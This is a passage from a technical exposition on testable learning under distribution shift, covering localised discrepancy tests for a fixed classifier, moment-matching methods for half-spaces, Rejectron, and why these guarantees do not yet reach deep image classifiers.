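The learner in the second row combines moment matching with a more direct check. If the training data determine the half-space's boundary very accurately, only inputs close to it have uncertain labels, and the learner can count how many test inputs fall there. If nearly all training labels are the same, the data don't determine the boundary accurately enough, so the learner instead uses matching moments to show that the rare label is also rare on the test data.

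Some classes are much harder to test than to learn. For convex sets with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, ordinary learning takes about 2^√d time at a fixed accuracy, but any testable learner needs time exponential in d. For d = 784, the exponents are 28 and 784, ignoring constants.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, reduced the running time for k half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin. It had been d to a power that grows with k/α, and is now a fixed power of d times a factor exponential in a power of k/α. They also proved the first lower bounds for algorithms that use only averages over the data. Even for a single half-space, such an algorithm can't be fast in both d and 1/α unless both labels are reasonably common.

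### Testing one model instead of all pairs

The ordinary discrepancy has to cover the worst models in H. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, show that a bound for the whole class can't avoid this: for some model in H, the target loss really does exceed the training loss by almost the full loss-class distance. But a developer deploys only one model. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, fix that model, h, and compare it only with a set N(h) of models near it:

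$$\text{disc}_{h,N}(P,Q)=\max_{f\in N(h)}\Big(\Pr_{Q}[h\ne f]-\Pr_{P}[h\ne f]\Big)$$

If the true labelling function belongs to N(h), the error of h on Q is at most its error on P plus this localised discrepancy. The source-guided discrepancy in the second section also fixes one model, but the other can be any model in H, and decreases count as well as increases.

For the move from the small shift to the large one, the localised discrepancy of the threshold at 0.5 is 0.0625 if N(h) contains every threshold, which is half the ordinary discrepancy. Restricting N(h) to thresholds within 0.02 of 0.5 would lower it to 0.025. That restriction isn't justified here, because the small shift produces no inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, so the training data can't show where in that interval the true threshold lies. A smaller neighbourhood makes the test easier, but it is justified only if training locates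 the true threshold more precisely.

Even with N(h) equal to the whole class, fixing h helps. Write the labels as −1 and +1, and suppose that the true function f lies between polynomials p and q, with p ≤ f ≤ q, whose average gap on the training inputs is at most α. Since f differs from p by at most q − p,

$$\mathbb E_Q[hf]\ge\mathbb E_Q[hp]-\mathbb E_Q[q-p]$$

Both averages on the right are combinations of moments, with or without h as a factor, so the learner can estimate them without labels. If they match the training data, the average of hf falls by at most 2α, so the disagreement between h and f rises by at most α. The earlier method required the average squared gap to be small, which is a stricter condition. Relaxing it made testing exponentially faster for constant-depth circuits and brought the error guarantee close to the unavoidable λ.

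For intersections of half-spaces with Gaussian training inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that a model with low error must have a boundary close to the true one almost everywhere. The test then only has to check that the new inputs aren't concentrated near the boundary of h, which takes polynomial time. It also accepts many distributions that differ greatly from the training data, including ones with several separate clusters. Detectors can tell most attacked images from clean ones, so a test that accepted only matching distributions would reject harmless attacks too.

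These tests measure a whole batch of inputs at once, so they can miss an attack that affects only a small share of it. If an attacker supplies 5% of the inputs and the rest come from the training distribution, the localised discrepancy is at most 0.05, even if h misclassifies every attacked input.

### The gap to deep networks

A half-space classifier is a single artificial neuron with a yes-or-no output. An intersection of k half-spaces is a network with one hidden layer of k such neurons, which outputs yes only if all of them do. The guarantees from 2023 and 2024 also require the training inputs to be Gaussian, log-concave or random bits. Photographs don't fit any of these descriptions, and an image classifier such as ResNet-18 has 18 layers and usually more than two classes.

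Rejectron makes no assumption about the inputs, but it fails for rich classes in a different way. With 50,000 training images, its guarantee is vacuous once the VC dimension exceeds about 1,500. The networks that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained to fit random labels on all of CIFAR-10 form a far richer class. In such a class, the search can probably find a model that agrees with h on 25,000 training images and disagrees with it on 25,000 others. Rejectron would then reject the entire batch, even if nobody had attacked it.

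A developer can still train an ordinary network to tell training inputs from test inputs, as in the letter experiment, and set its threshold using clean images held back from training. This gives a reliable rejection rate on clean images but does not bound the error on the attacked images it accepts, because training may miss a difference that a better network would have found.
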